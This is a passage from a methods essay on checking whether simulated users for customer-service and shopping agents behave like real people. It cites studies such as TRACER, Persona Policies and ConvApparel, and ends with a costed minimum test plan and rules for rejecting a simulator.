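But someone who reads one pair at a time can't see how often a behavior occurs. Only 12.2% of the fine-tuned model's users left their contact details with the merchant, compared with 51.2% of the real users in the test set, yet readers took that model's conversation for the real one 38% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the share of users who left contact details to 50.5%, so TRACER largely corrected an error that the reading test was unlikely to reveal. The annotators also marked 27.2% of TRACER's conversations as too cooperative, only slightly fewer than the 30.4% before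 reinforcement learning. That may matter more than the 49.5% to a developer who wants difficult users.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tested its search method, Persona Policies, with fewer conversations. The researchers recruited 20 people online and dropped four who didn't finish the study or failed to recognize an obvious bot. The other 16 read a total of 87 retail conversations and labelled each customer as human or bot, or said they were unsure.

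| Customer | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0% |
| Persona Policies | 80.4% |
| Default simulator | 46.5% |

The default simulator's shortfall is too large to be chance, but the near tie between Persona Policies and real people is less certain. If each kind of customer supplied a third of the conversations, there were 29 of each, and the difference between two rates near 80% has a margin of error of about 20 points. Persona Policies could be 15 points less convincing than people, and a test this small would often miss the difference. The judgments correlated at 0.49 with the random forest's human-likeness scores, which supports using the score as a rough guide, though some of the correlation probably comes from the default simulator being easy to tell apart from the other two.

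A result near chance can also mean that the judges haven't been trained to spot the differences. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to tell real shoppers from simulated ones. With instructions but no training, it was right 57% of the time. After fine-tuning on thousands of labelled conversations, it was right 99% of the time. Even a simple classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 92%, so the simulated shoppers were easy to detect with training.

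A result near chance from a weak panel rules out little. If judges notice a giveaway in a share $c$ of pairs and guess in the rest, their accuracy is $c+(1-c)/2$. If 10% of pairs contain a giveaway, judges who always notice it will be right 55% of the time, and judges who notice it half the time will be right 52.5% of the time. Telling 52.5% from 50% reliably takes about 3,100 judgments. A developer should therefore include a simulator known to be bad in the test, and ignore a result near chance if the panel can't identify that simulator either.

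When a simulator has been optimized to be difficult, each pair should consist of two failed conversations on the same task, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. Otherwise readers may pick out the simulated user just because its conversation went badly.

### Reacting to a bad agent

A simulator optimized to be difficult is rewarded when something goes wrong, so its reactions to the agent's mistakes matter more than its reactions to good service. If the agent cancels the wrong order, the task may still succeed when the customer objects at once, but it will probably fail when the customer doesn't notice. Logs contain relatively few examples of customers reacting to mistakes, and if the logs come from an older agent, its mistakes may differ from the current agent's.

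Meshi and colleagues built a good shopping assistant and a bad one to find out how people react to each. The good one was helpful and had a strong search engine. The bad one had instructions to misread keywords subtly and dwell on irrelevant trivia, and its search engine used only part of the information about each product. The researchers hired 897 people to shop for clothes as if for themselves, and randomly assigned 80% of the tasks to the good assistant and 20% to the bad one. After each of the 4,146 conversations, the shopper rated how they had felt at each turn.

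People in this study were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups differed only by chance before the conversation began. In ordinary logs, people with awkward requests get worse service, so it is hard to tell whether the service annoyed them or they were already annoyed.

Reported frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Shoppers accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most people did not become furious even with an assistant designed to be annoying, so a simulator that responds furiously to every mistake probably exaggerates how angry real users get.

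The researchers then tried three simulated shoppers. The first had only a prompt, the second also received the three most similar real conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was a model fine-tuned on real conversations. In the main test, all three were tested with the bad assistant, but the two that used real conversations had data only from the good one. In a shorter account, also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the prompted shopper stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The other two became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had.

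But the trained classifier identified nearly all of these conversations as simulated, giving them an average human-likeness score of 0.004. A simulated user can evidently react to mistakes in roughly the right way and still be easy to detect. Such a user may be better for finding an agent's weaknesses than one with perfect style but the wrong reactions.

The comparison should include both the level of a behavior and how much it changes with the quality of the agent. Suppose 10% of people push back against a good agent and 30% against a bad one. A simulator that pushes back 30% of the time with either agent would match people's behavior with the bad agent, but it would not be reacting to the agent's quality as people do.

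Frustration is also hard to judge from a transcript. A language model's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the frustration shoppers reported, and human readers did no better, at 0.12. The model exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. A developer who uses a model to rate frustration should have it rate both the real and the simulated conversations, because comparing its ratings of simulated shoppers with real shoppers' own reports would mix two kinds of measurement.

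Asking people how a user would react costs less than a live experiment. Chen and colleagues had three annotators read 200 conversations and say whether each sales tactic should raise, lower or not affect the user's interest. TRACER agreed with the annotators in 88.7% of cases where they expected a decrease, 81.0% where they expected an increase and 74.2% where they expected no change. These rates measure agreement with what readers consider plausible, and readers can share a mistaken idea of how annoyed customers behave.

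ConvApparel tested one kind of bad agent in one kind of shop. It did not test how people respond to an agent that repeats itself, talks too much or refuses a refund. A developer can run a more relevant test by deliberately introducing a mistake that their own agent makes, such as changing the wrong order, and comparing how people and simulated users respond.

### Checking failures against real use

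To learn whether the agent fails with real people the way it does in simulation, the developer has to have people use it, then compare how often it fails and what it gets wrong in both settings. Reading tests and planted mistakes don't show whether the failures match.

Simulators have a mixed record of matching how often agents fail with real people. Failure rates in DIAL's simulations correlated well with those in real use. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, agents did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people, and in *MIMESIS* they did better with frontier models simulating users than with people.

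A simulator can also rank agents correctly but get their rates wrong. Chen and colleagues tested seven sales assistants with TRACER playing the customer, then had people play the customer with each assistant in 100 of the same situations. The table shows how often the customer left contact details.

| Assistant | TRACER as customer | People playing the customer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 47% |
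| Qwen3-235B | 55.7% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4% | 40% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 49.3% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 30% |

The rank correlation is 0.955, so TRACER would be a good guide for choosing an assistant. But its rates are 7 to 20 points higher than the human ones. The gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-4B is 18 points with people and only 7 with TRACER, so much of the small model's weakness doesn't show up in the simulator. With 100 conversations each, the human figures have margins of error of about 10 points. The people were also acting, and may have been more reluctant than real customers to hand over contact details, which could explain part of the difference.

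For a hardened simulator, the failure rate is less useful to compare than the mistakes themselves, because developers build the simulator to make agents fail more often than real people do. There appears to be no published test of whether agents make the same mistakes with people.

A developer could start by sorting the simulated failures by what the agent did wrong, such as skipping a confirmation or booking the wrong date, and then look for each mistake in conversations with people. Finding a mistake there shows that the agent also makes it with real users. Not finding it is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't, because a hardened simulator is meant to expose rare mistakes, and a mistake that never appears in 300 human conversations could still have a true rate as high as 1%.

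When a failure has appeared only in simulation, developers can test it by having people try the simulated user's tactic in their own words. Suppose the agent fails in simulation when a customer reveals three requests one at a time. The developer gives 20 participants the same task and asks them to reveal the requests one at a time, without showing them the simulated messages. If the agent never fails with them, the failure probably depended on the simulator's wording. If it fails with 40% of them, and 5% of customers in the logs reveal requests this way, the tactic causes failures with about 2% of all customers.

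The comparison should also cover mistakes that occur with real people but never in simulation. These mistakes show what the simulator is missing, and reading simulated conversations won't reveal them.

### Training an agent and trying it on people

The most expensive test also comes closest to measuring what developers want from a simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* provides the best evidence so far. The study trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

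The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one each time.

| Comparison | First assistant preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with prompted user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
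| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with prompted user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the prompted user raised the judges' score for the assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to that simulator, but people saw no improvement over the untrained version. Scores with the training simulator are therefore poor evidence that an agent has become better at helping people.

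The fine-tuned user was more realistic than the prompted one, but it was also harder to satisfy. The untrained assistant scored 60.9 with the fine-tuned user and 68.5 with the prompted one, so difficulty might explain some of the benefit of training with the fine-tuned user. Another arm of the study started each conversation with a real user's first message and then prompted the simulator to show difficult habits, such as impatience and careless typing. The untrained assistant scored 63.1 with these users, so they were almost as hard to satisfy as the fine-tuned one. On WildBench, a benchmark made from real conversations, language-model judges still preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user over the one trained with these difficult users in 58.5% of comparisons. Realism therefore seems to help beyond making the user harder to satisfy. However, people did not compare those two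 assistants, and none of the assistants used tools.

Only some measures of realism predicted which simulator would train the best assistant. Simulators that were closer to real people in message length and in when they ended the conversation tended to train better assistants, but similarity in word length and capitalization didn't show this pattern.

The live trial in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* is closer to customer service. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a 31-billion-parameter agent on the same amount of data. One copy learned only from conversations with the default simulator, and the other from a mixture that included Persona Policies. Then 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents, without knowing which was which.

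| Result | Default simulator only | With Persona Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 116 | 123 |
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Customer thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |

The difference in success is 6.9 points, with a rough 95% interval from −5 to +19 points. The interval would be wider if it accounted for each person holding several chats. When chats are compared within tasks, the odds of success are twice as high, which is more encouraging, but this result comes from the same 36 people.

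The trial's design also limits what it shows about realism. After each reply, the screen could offer the participant two suggestions, one cooperative and one resistant, such as doubting the agent or withholding a detail. Participants wrote their own messages and could ignore the suggestions. But Persona Policies also adds resistance to simulated customers, so the trial may have nudged people toward behavior that one of the agents had been trained on. The agents might differ less with customers who don't see such suggestions.

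Even a clear improvement would not prove that the simulated users were realistic, since practice with unrealistic users can help too. To test realism, a trial needs a third agent trained on equally difficult but less realistic users.

### A minimum test plan

One trial can supply the human conversations for all four tests. The developer trains two agents from the same model with the same amount of data, one with the realistic base simulator and one with the hardened simulator, and then has people talk to both.

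Suppose the first agent should succeed with 60% of people, and a rise to 70% would justify the extra work. With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of chats per agent is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.45}{0.01}\approx353.$$

The 1.96 sets 95% confidence, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If each participant holds four chats, those chats are not independent. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the required sample grows by a factor of $1+3\times0.1=1.3$, to about 460 chats per agent, or 920 chats with 230 people in total. At five minutes a chat and $15 an hour, participants would cost about $1,150 before fees. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the Persona Policies trial would take about 720 chats per agent, even if each participant held only one chat.

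Participants should receive facts as they need them, with no suggestions about how to behave. Each then has a fifth chat with an agent that makes a planned mistake. The hardened simulator does the same tasks with the same agents. If the two trained agents fail 40% and 30% of the time, the main trial produces about 320 failed conversations with people. The developer pairs these with simulated failures on the same tasks and shows the pairs to a trained panel.

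The developer should fix the rule for rejecting the simulator before collecting any data. The thresholds below are judgment calls. They would reject a hardened simulator if any of these is true:

- **The panel can tell.** It picks the real person in more than 54% of the 320 pairs. At 54% or below, the 95% interval stays under 60%, which is the accuracy that judges would reach if they noticed a giveaway in a fifth of the pairs. The result counts only if the same panel identifies the default simulator at least 80% of the time.
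- **People don't react that way.** After the planned mistake, at least a tenth of the simulated users do something that none of the 230 participants did. A reaction missing from all 230 chats probably belongs to fewer than 1.3% of people.
- **The failures don't recur.** Of the agent's ten most common mistakes in simulation, more than half neither appear in the chats with people nor recur when 20 participants try the same tactic.

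A simulator that passes can be used to look for an agent's weaknesses. Before adopting it for training, the developer should also require that an agent trained on it succeed more often with real people, with a 95% interval for the improvement entirely above zero.
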